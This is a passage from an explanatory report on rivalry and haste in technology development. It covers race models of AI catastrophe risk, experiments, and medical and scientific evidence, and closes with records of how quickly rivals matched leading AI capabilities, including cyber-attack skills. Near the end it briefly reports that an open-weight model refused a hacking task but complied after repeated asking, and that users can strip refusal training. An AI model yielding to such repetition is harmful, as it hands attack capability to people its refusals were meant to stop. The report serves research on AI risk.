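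The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. Only the 69 months is therefore a result of the model, since the 18 months is an input. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the laboratories won't choose to do that much research however strong the contest is. The risk could plausibly be below 12%, since Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

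In this model, partial measures reduce the chance of catastrophe much less than the common rule does. If one laboratory alone slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all laboratories must raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the chance falls to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, not to slow the race.

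Publishing everything would slow the race as much as the common rule does, even though rivals could copy every finding at once, because no laboratory could get ahead. Each laboratory's work would also move a single shared frontier. Extra research by one of the three would bring its own arrival forward by only a third as much as before, which matches the third of the hazard that it counts. Its private calculation would therefore give the same result as the industry's. Fudenberg and Tirole's result that very fast copying can weaken the race to adopt follows a similar logic. Gan warns that real publication falls short of this ideal because releases are delayed, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Publishing a finished model's weights also falls short if the research behind the next model stays secret.

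More laboratories mean a faster race here too. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four, when each newcomer brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In that model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

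Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size beyond which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it raises the danger on one side of that critical size and lowers it on the other. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances, which leaves open whether these measures would help now.

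### Tests that fall behind

Rivalry can also weaken assessment without shortening it, by leaving developers with poorer tests. The model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* ranks dangers by severity and treats a set of tests as a way of finding the worst danger that a system can achieve. The tests can miss a danger that is present but can't find one that isn't, so the result is a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive to all the dangers in question, the chance that they show that a system has crossed a given threshold is

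1 − e^(−*k* × *x*)

where *k* is the sensitivity of the tests and *x* is how far past the threshold the system has got. If *k* is 2, the tests have a 90% chance of detecting the crossing once the system is 1.15 units past it. If *k* is 1, they reach 90% only at 2.3 units. Halving the sensitivity doubles how far a system gets before the tests are likely to sound the alarm.

In simulations of how testing develops over time, competition between developers either stops them from building up the resources that good tests need or stops anyone from acting on the results. New tests take time to build, so work on them has to start before the system they are meant for exists. The paper recommends dividing funding between tests for dangers near the current frontier and tests for more severe ones, which limits how late a warning can come.

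### How copies multiply a flaw

In the race models, harm is a single catastrophe that ends the game. Copied products more often cause harm through a flaw that persists until someone notices it and the developer fixes it. Whether more copies increase this harm depends on how people discover the flaw.

Suppose, for illustration, that a product has a million users and a flaw that someone has a 10% chance of noticing in any given week. Discovery takes ten weeks on average, so users are exposed for 10 million user-weeks. Now suppose that four rivals release copies with the same flaw, each with a million users, and that all five firms share what they find. The chance that at least one firm notices the flaw in a given week is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so discovery takes about 2.4 weeks on average. With five million users exposed, the total is about 12 million user-weeks. If each product has a different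 flaw, sharing doesn't help, and the total is 50 million user-weeks.

Repair takes time as well. If it takes eight weeks, every user is exposed for eight weeks more:

| | Exposure before discovery | Exposure including repair |
|---|---|---|
| One product | 10 million user-weeks | 18 million |
| Five products with the same flaw, findings shared | 12 million | 52 million |
| Five products with different flaws | 50 million | 90 million |

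If firms could repair the shared flaw immediately, the four copies would increase exposure by only about a fifth, because five sets of users would be looking for the same problem. With an eight-week repair, the copies nearly triple exposure, and the multiple approaches five as repair time increases. If the firms keep their findings to themselves, a shared flaw causes as much exposure as five different ones.

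Rivals that reuse the original's code, as some of the OpenClaw spin-offs did, are likely to inherit its flaws. This is less dangerous if they also pass on bug reports and can update their products quickly. Fixes are harder to deliver for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights and some users will keep running the flawed version.

### Disputed assumptions

The race models assume that a careless developer gains from its speed, but damage to its reputation can erase that gain. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. If skipping them makes a team one and a half times as fast as a careful rival, its market share rises from 50% to 60%. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, the team still does worse on average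 by skipping them if the chance of exposure is greater than one in six. That chance depends on whether customers can learn which products are unsafe, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most of them can.

The models also differ in who suffers the harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster ruins everyone, whereas in *To regulate or not* (2019) the setback falls only on the developer that took the risk. Liability law moves a real market towards the second case. If each laboratory in Gan's model took into account all the hazard it adds, roughly as perfect liability between laboratories would make it do, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% only to 33%, because the laboratories would still be competing.

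The value of being first is also uncertain, because late entrants often do well. Askell and colleagues say they are analyzing pessimistic scenarios in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. They add that AI development may have no finish line. In a race that never ends, firms still hurry to stay ahead, but no single release decides the outcome. Models of a race with one winner also fit copying poorly, because the losers release their products too. The losers' precautions then matter as well as the winner's, and someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the copy with the weakest safeguards.

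*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner gains and overlook how much racing increases the danger and provokes opponents to race too. In the two-firm example, rushing alone would earn less than $12 million and rushing together much less than $6 million. If that is right, developers that race are misjudging their own interests, and a model in which everyone calculates correctly can't explain why they race.

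Most of these models also assume that firms care only about their own payoffs. Askell and colleagues use that assumption to study a worst case, but don't find it plausible, since the people who run and staff AI companies care how their products affect others. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can lead them to do so.

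## Experiments and statistical studies of rivalry and haste

Race models predict what rational players would do under payoffs chosen by the modeller. Experiments and records of real competition are needed to find out what people actually do. Researchers have studied rivalry and haste in an online game, among scientists who map proteins, and among hospitals deciding whether to adopt new treatments. A study of drug approvals adds evidence on time pressure from a deadline rather than a rival.

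### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play a game in which two technology companies raced each other. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

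Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. But choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

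Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players facing a 90% maximum to choose Safe more often than players facing a 60% maximum. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Instead, both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time from the second round on, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict how often they chose it.

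The payoffs may explain the first failure. Here is what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race, the expected length, against an opponent who always chose Safe:

| Maximum risk | Never Unsafe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 points | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 points | 99 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to win this race, and it adds little risk even when the maximum risk is 90%. Raising the maximum heavily penalizes constant Unsafe choices but barely deters the first one.

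Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the other two groups had behaved. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which was barely a statistically significant difference from each of the other groups. But the groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 67 of the 97 players in the 10% group and 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the three groups don't differ significantly.

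The researchers emphasise results from exploratory analyses, which they chose after the main predictions had failed. Such results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because someone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round on.

The opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. Among players who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest regression). This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

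A second kind of regression, which Domingos and Han had planned in advance, allows for the possibility that some pairs play Unsafe more than others throughout the race. In such a pair, one player's Unsafe choice will often follow the other's even if neither is reacting. In this regression the coefficient drops to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and it is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). So players probably did respond to their opponents, but the size of the response is uncertain.

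The effect of race position, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). This effect is not significant if the regression omits each player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply a small effect in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The data are consistent with a fear of falling behind in some situations but don't show that it drove unsafe play in general.

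These figures are associations. Domingos and Han point out that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so one can't treat the previous round as an independent cause of the next. A larger limitation is that the competitive structure never varied. Every player had one rival and the same prize, and nobody developed a technology alone, so the experiment can't show how much more risk people take when they have a rival. Since Unsafe paid more in every round, someone playing alone might have chosen it often too.

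Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who follow simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move. Two copiers who both start with Safe, or both with Unsafe, repeat that choice for the whole race, which is one way recklessness could persist. In the simulation, copiers who start with Unsafe do best at a maximum risk of 60%, and copiers who start with Safe do best at 90%. The simulation matches the real players only approximately, and the match improves when the simulated players make many random choices.

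Most earlier experiments studied contests without a technology race. According to Domingos and Han, these experiments show that people often take more risks when doing so can improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The exception they mention is Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), in which people competed in a repeated patent race without knowing how the technology or the competition would develop.

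### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so every team has to decide how long to keep improving its work when another team might publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this competition affects the quality of the work.

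The field has unusually good records. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that timestamps each project's progress. Hill and Stein could therefore see how quickly a team had finished and whether another team had been working on the same structure at the time. The archive also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. One of these scores, resolution, depends on how fine a detail the experiment captured, and scientists can't inflate it.

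Hill and Stein also needed to know which projects were worth racing for, so they measured each project's potential by predicting how many citations the structure would receive. They based the predictions on facts that a scientist could look up before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.

Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely than projects at the 10th to be in a race with another team, an increase of 60%. Teams finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of those projects was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

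The difficulty of mapping important proteins probably doesn't fully explain the lower quality of their structures. Harder projects should take longer, but these finished two months early, and controlling for complexity made little difference to the estimates. Hill and Stein also compared structural-genomics groups with other scientists. Structural-genomics groups have federal funding to map a wide variety of proteins, and they care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the only cause, quality should fall with potential by the same amount in both groups, but it fell more steeply among the scientists who had to compete.

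The comparison isn't a perfect control, because nobody assigned scientists to the two groups at random. Hill and Stein help fill this gap with a survey experiment, in which they described hypothetical projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how competitive each project seemed. The researchers expected to work faster and make fewer quality checks when they thought competition was strong. The survey recorded what researchers said they would do, not what they did, but unlike the race game, it varied beliefs about rivalry at random.

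Other teams later returned to the same structures and recovered most of the lost quality. But it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down, because improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment, and repeating a typical one costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions about costs.

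These sums are the cost of fixing the problems that haste caused. Whether the structures came out prematurely also depends on how much other scientists gained by having them two months earlier. That gain could be large for a protein that matters to drug research.

The scientists in this study are also racing to make the first demonstration. Once one team has published, the others have lost most of what they were competing for and have less reason to cut their checks short. A company copying a rival's AI product is in the same position as these scientists only if, as in pre-emption theory, it can still be first at something.

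### Drug reviews close to a deadline

Deadlines can show what haste does without rivalry. Under an arrangement in which drug companies help pay for reviews, the US Food and Drug Administration promises to decide on 90% of applications to sell new drugs within ten months, or within six for drugs it considers a priority. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

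In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its review deadline with drugs that had received more time and scrutiny. The drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline are better compared with drugs approved soon after it than with early approvals. Suppose reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and difficult ones take all the available time. Approvals just before the deadline would then include an unusual number of difficult drugs, which might cause more problems however carefully the reviewers worked. Comparing them with early approvals would confuse the effects of difficulty with those of haste. Drugs approved soon after the deadline were probably about as difficult, but their reviewers had let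 the deadline pass and taken longer.

Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA immediately rejected the conclusion and prepared a rebuttal. The dispute later extended to the study's data. Withdrawals and serious warnings are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs can change such a result a lot. It is therefore safer to treat the finding as a contested sign that rushed reviews miss problems than to rely on the size of the effect.

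Even if the finding were undisputed, it would cover only the harm from faster review. The FDA cut its average review by 14 months, which also brought useful drugs to patients sooner. A count of safety problems leaves out the people who would have gone untreated in those months.

### Hospitals that move ahead of the evidence

Hospitals compete for patients and doctors, partly by offering new treatments. German hospitals can use any device with the European Union's CE mark unless a national committee has excluded it. The EU has historically demanded less evidence for that mark than American regulators may require.

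Dreger, Eckhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of innovative medical technologies in German inpatient care*, followed 21 new technologies between 2005 and 2017. For each year, they compared how widely hospitals used a technology with the results of the randomised trials published about it. They put every technology into one of six categories for each year:

| | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Little or no evidence |
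|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Success | Hazard | Overadoption |
| Cautious use | Underadoption | Vigilance | Prudence |

"Prudence" and "Overadoption" together made up nearly three-quarters of the years, and "Success" made up 17%. Good evidence was therefore usually missing, but hospitals weren't reckless in all of those years, because "Prudence" covers hospitals that held back. Several of the technologies spread widely despite the lack of good evidence, much as bone-marrow transplants for breast cancer had in the United States.

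Dreger and colleagues give the example of CoStar, a drug-coated stent (a tube that holds an artery open). The EU had already licensed it when an American approval trial found higher rates of repeat procedures and heart attacks. Only the American assessment, which was more demanding, exposed the harm in time to keep the stent off the market. Rivalry between hospitals did not cause this difference, and Dreger and colleagues did not measure rivalry.

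Wide use doesn't automatically produce the missing evidence either. Rombey, Eckhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the (research) gap*, measured what share of the German hospitals using each of 13 new technologies had also taken part in research on it. The share ranged from 0.3% to 29.4% for 12 of the technologies and was 60.7% for the other, a way of replacing a heart valve through a blood vessel. Most of the studies had no comparison group. A hospital can save money and staff time by leaving research to others, because the results are available to every hospital.

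### When rivalry speeds adoption and when it slows it

The early spread of drug-coated stents, which became available in the United States in April 2003, gives the clearest evidence that competition can speed adoption. In *The Effect of Physician and Hospital Market Structure on Medical Technology Diffusion*, Karaca‐Mandic, Town and Wilcock (2016) analysed claims from 2003 and 2004 under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They asked whether patients who needed a stent were more likely to get a drug-coated one where practices or hospitals faced more competition.

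A practice might face little competition because its new stents had drawn patients away from other practices, so adoption could have affected market share rather than the reverse. To address this, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues used the distances between patients, doctors and hospitals, which affect where patients go but don't depend on who offers the new stent.

The stents spread faster where cardiology practices faced more competition, but competition between hospitals made no detectable difference. In a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues suggest that this is because hospitals had to buy the stents, while cardiologists could match a competitor at almost no cost, though both wanted to keep their patients.

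Other studies have found a similar link for whole hospital markets. *Hospital market concentration and the use of mechanical circulatory support devices* cites research in which patients in more competitive markets were more likely to have keyhole surgery for colon cancer, aneurysm repair through a blood vessel, or robotic surgery. Its own analysis found that by 2009 competition also helped predict which heart-attack patients in shock received a mechanical pump.

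*Diffusing Innovations Under Market Competition* (Jin, Lien and Tao, 2025) found the opposite result for stents in Taipei. It used a statistical model of how patients chose hospitals and how hospitals decided which stents to offer and at what price. More competition lowered prices, which made hospitals less interested in adopting the new stents.

German scanners also seem to show rivalry slowing adoption. Dreger, Langhoff and Henschke (2021), in *Adoption of large-scale medical equipment*, studied which hospital sites had CT, MRI and PET scanners between 2010 and 2017. For each site, they counted how many others within a set driving time already had the same machine:

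| Scanner | Driving time | Change in the chance of having one, for each equipped site nearby |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 30 minutes | −0.1 percentage points |
| MRI | 45 minutes | −0.2 |
| PET | 60 minutes | −0.4 |

These small effects add up in large cities, where a hospital could have dozens of equipped neighbours. With 89 such sites, the most in the data, the MRI effect reaches almost 18 percentage points. Only about one site in 25 had a PET scanner, so a drop of 0.4 points cuts the usual chance of having one by roughly a tenth. The effect was more than three times as large for PET scanners within ten minutes' drive. The effect was weakest for CT scanners, which most sites already had.

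This study measures haste only indirectly, by whether a site had a scanner in a given year. Most of the variation is between hospitals rather than within one hospital over time. The negative effect may partly reflect a sensible division of labour, in which a small hospital sends patients to a nearby hospital's scanner. The explanatory variable also counts neighbours that already had a scanner, rather than rivals that might be about to buy one.

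Horwitz, Hsuan and Nichols (2018), in *The Role of Hospital and Market Characteristics in Invasive Cardiac Service Diffusion*, followed American hospitals' adoption of three heart procedures from 1996 to 2014. A hospital was substantially more likely to add a procedure if its competitors were also adding new ones, and less likely if more of the people nearby could already get that procedure at another hospital. The first effect was stronger, so hospitals tended to duplicate services instead of bringing them to people who had none.

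A rival's scanner can make a hospital more or less likely to buy its own, as an invented example shows. A scanner costs a hospital €400,000 a year to own and run, and two hospitals with scanners split the scans equally. In town A, patients go elsewhere only for the scan. In town B, they also have their surgery at the hospital that scanned them, so a hospital without a scanner loses €250,000 a year in surgery to a rival that has one.

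| | Value of all scans | Worth of a scanner with no rival | Worth if a rival already has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | €600,000 | €600,000, so the hospital buys | €300,000, so it doesn't |
| Town B | €360,000 | €360,000, so it doesn't buy | €430,000, so it does |

In town A the rival has already met much of the demand, which leaves too little for a second scanner. In town B the second hospital buys a scanner to keep its existing business. Both hospitals in town B then pay €400,000 a year for €180,000 worth of scans, and they would be better off if neither had bought.

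Price competition can reverse the outcome in town B. If the two hospitals compete on price until a scan brings in a third less, a second scanner is worth only €370,000, so the hospital doesn't buy it. Jin and colleagues describe this effect. If someone else pays for the scanners, each town gets two. The American cardiologists were in a similar position, since they didn't pay for the stents.

Rivalry speeds adoption when a firm would lose existing customers without the technology and when adopting is cheap. It slows adoption when the first supplier has met most of the demand, or when competition will push prices too low to recover the cost. Faster adoption isn't necessarily worse for patients. Horwitz and colleagues didn't measure welfare, and they note that the patterns they found could raise or lower it depending on whether a market had an unmet need.

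### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

A hospital that adopts a stent buys another company's invention and uses it to serve its own patients. That is more like building a product on an open-weight model or free code, as the firms that copied OpenClaw did, than like training a rival model from scratch. Building on free code is also cheap, and a company such as Tencent has existing users to lose, so such copying looks more like town B. A developer that must spend hundreds of millions of dollars to enter a market where prices are falling may be more like town A.

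Hospital markets are local, and the German effect faded with distance, whereas an AI product can reach a rival's customers everywhere on the day it launches. That reach should make firms more worried about losing customers, but also more discouraged when a rival has already won them. The hospital studies therefore give qualified support to the second link, that rivalry speeds copying, and suggest that it will hold for some AI products but not others.

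Experiments and statistical studies offer less evidence on the first link, whether a rival's demonstration leads firms to act. Horwitz and colleagues found that hospitals adopt when their competitors do, but a generous new payment rate or a favourable clinical trial could also make them all adopt in the same year. None of these studies compares what firms did after a rival's demonstration with what they would have done without it.

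Hill and Stein have the best evidence for the third link, that rivalry shortens assessment. They studied scientists with careers at stake rather than a £2 prize, measured quality objectively, and had a comparison group with weaker reasons to hurry. A scientist deciding whether to run another check faces a choice quite like a developer's, since both weigh a better result against the chance that someone else gets there first. But the scientist usually answers to a small team, while an AI company may have safety staff, lawyers and large customers who can object to an early launch. The company also has far more money at stake, which could push it to hurry more. It's hard to say which difference matters more, so the result is better evidence that rivalry shortens AI developers' assessments than of how much it shortens them.

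The race game provides only a little evidence about AI deployment. Its results are consistent with the idea that one competitor's carelessness makes another's more likely, which would matter for AI companies that can see each other cutting back on testing. But its players chose between two buttons marked Safe and Unsafe and bore all the risk themselves. A manager choosing a launch date rarely has such clearly labeled options, and much of the possible harm falls on other people.

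The evidence for the fourth link, from shorter assessment to avoidable harm, is mixed. Haste made protein structures worse, but later teams mostly repaired them. Rushed drug reviews may have let through more dangerous drugs, though the FDA disputes this. The CoStar case shows that stricter approval rules can catch a harm that looser ones let through, but not whether more time alone would have caught it. Medical researchers also knew which outcomes to count and could run a trial to count them, whereas testers of a new AI capability may not know what harm to look for.

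An AI version of Hill and Stein's study would need developers that build similar models but lose little by releasing late, and there are few of those. It would also need a measure of quality as hard to dispute as the resolution of a protein structure, but developers mostly test and score their own models.

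## Records of how quickly AI capabilities have been copied

Test scores and release dates show how soon rivals caught up with a leading AI model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps some of the most complete records. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and includes only models with at least four results. Epoch mostly measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Developers of open-weight models often have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, so the quickest rivals may catch up much sooner than open-weight developers do.

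### Computing a capability lag

The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It scored 152.7 in Epoch AI's table, where the leading closed models of the preceding months have these scores:

| Closed model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 |
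| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |

The lag of open models is measured from the last day on which no closed model was better than GLM-5.2, which was 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out. GLM-5.2 was therefore about seven months behind when Z.ai released it, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

The scores are uncertain, however. Epoch gives a range of 149 to 160 for GLM-5.2, so its main estimates use a more lenient rule. Epoch recalculates the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If GLM-5.2 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro but failed it against GPT-5.3 Codex, its lag would be 4.3 months.

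### Average lags and time in the lead

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to reach the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for a while.

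For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score. This doesn't show that copying has slowed, because four months is well within the earlier study's margin of error, and that study averaged over levels of capability while this one averaged over days.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The average lag for open-weight models is shorter, possibly in part because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models early in the period.

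Models at the very top are overtaken faster. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

Not all of these changes involved a rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, outscored the same company's GPT-5.4 Pro seven weeks after that model came out. A new leader may also be only slightly better than the last one, and better at different things. The figures still show roughly what a developer gives up by waiting. With four more weeks of testing, a typical leading model would lose over half its time in first place if rivals kept to their own launch dates. The lost profit would depend on whether customers switch whenever the lead changes,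 which the index doesn't measure.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones. Epoch thinks the developers of open models may train more aggressively towards the public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimated the difference using 17 benchmarks. For each, it recorded when a closed model first passed a given score and how much later an open model did. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

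Some of that difference may come from how the tests were run. Several testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and this sometimes makes the models perform slightly worse. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some private benchmarks, because OpenAI had access to part of one, and companies could have seen questions from others when testers submitted them to the companies' models. But developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, even if they never see the questions. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the lag on real work is therefore longer still.

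The other reason is that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, so a rival that matches the best public model may still be far behind what the leader has in-house. Competitors can't react to a model they've never heard of, so secret models don't affect how fast a demonstrated capability spreads. But when a developer announces a model and gives it only to selected users, the model may have too few public results to get a score, which affects the measured lag.

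Other errors overstate the gap. Epoch noted in October 2025 that it hadn't yet been able to score some of the newest open models, which made the latest gap look larger than it probably was.

### Single capabilities

An index averages over many skills, so it can't show how quickly rivals matched any one of them. For a single capability, one can compare the date on which a developer announced it with the date on which a well-known rival announced its own version:

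| Capability | Demonstration | Rival's version | Time between | Basis for calling it a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large language model | GPT-3 (OpenAI), 28 May 2020 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs), 11 August 2021 | 14 months | Similar size |
| Very large language model | GPT-3 (OpenAI), 28 May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta), 3 May 2022 | 23 months | Similar size and test results |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | o1-preview (OpenAI), 12 September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek), 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months | Passed the same scores on several benchmarks |
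| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), 22 October 2024 | Operator (OpenAI), 23 January 2025 | 3 months | Same kind of product |
| "Deep research": searching the web and writing a report | Gemini Deep Research (Google), 11 December 2024 | Deep research (OpenAI), 2 February 2025 | 53 days | Same kind of product |
| Attacking computer networks | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 23 April 2026 | 16 days | Matched an early version only |

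The table is weak evidence that copying is getting faster, even though the times seem to shrink from over a year to two weeks. Most of these cases are famous partly because a rival followed quickly, and a capability that nobody copied for two years would be less likely to be included. The standard for a match also varies. DeepSeek had to reach particular scores, while OpenAI only had to launch a product that did a similar job to Google's.

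The last row is the most misleading. When GPT-5.5 came out, it seemed to equal Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, not the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

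Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index that mostly measures how well a model can exploit known software weaknesses. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Allowing for the 16 days between them, GPT-5.5 was behind Mythos Preview by roughly four months of progress at the trend's pace. That estimate is rough, since the 90% confidence intervals are 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

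Rivals may have had little catching up to do in finding weaknesses, as opposed to exploiting them. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. "Network attack" therefore covers at least two capabilities, and rivals may have been months behind in exploiting weaknesses while already close in finding them.

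### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in these skills, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also built simulated networks that a model must break into step by step without help. On one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model that AISI tested, did worse on this network than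 a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been a leader in cyber tasks even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

GLM-5.2 shows how much a lag depends on the test. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another general index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found a lag about half as long as the one from Epoch's index:

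| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, if the open model must score higher | 7 months |

It is also unclear whether the cyber gap is still narrowing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

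Closed models also keep improving while open ones catch up. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. This gap is consistent with a lag of a few months, because the closed models had improved so much in that time.

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Nobody can monitor or ban the users of an open-weight model, and those users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but complied when asked a few more times. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

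### Copying, parallel work or distillation

Two similar releases a few months apart have at least three possible explanations. The second developer may have copied the idea, already been working on it, or distilled the first developer's model.

Copying is easiest to establish when the copier acknowledges it, as Meta's researchers did when they stated that they built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that got close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited public information. It compares such cases to the four-minute mile, since other laboratories may put more effort into a problem once they know that someone has solved it. The AlphaFold case supports the first of the four links, that demonstration prompts copying, although the academics weren't competing for AlphaFold's customers.

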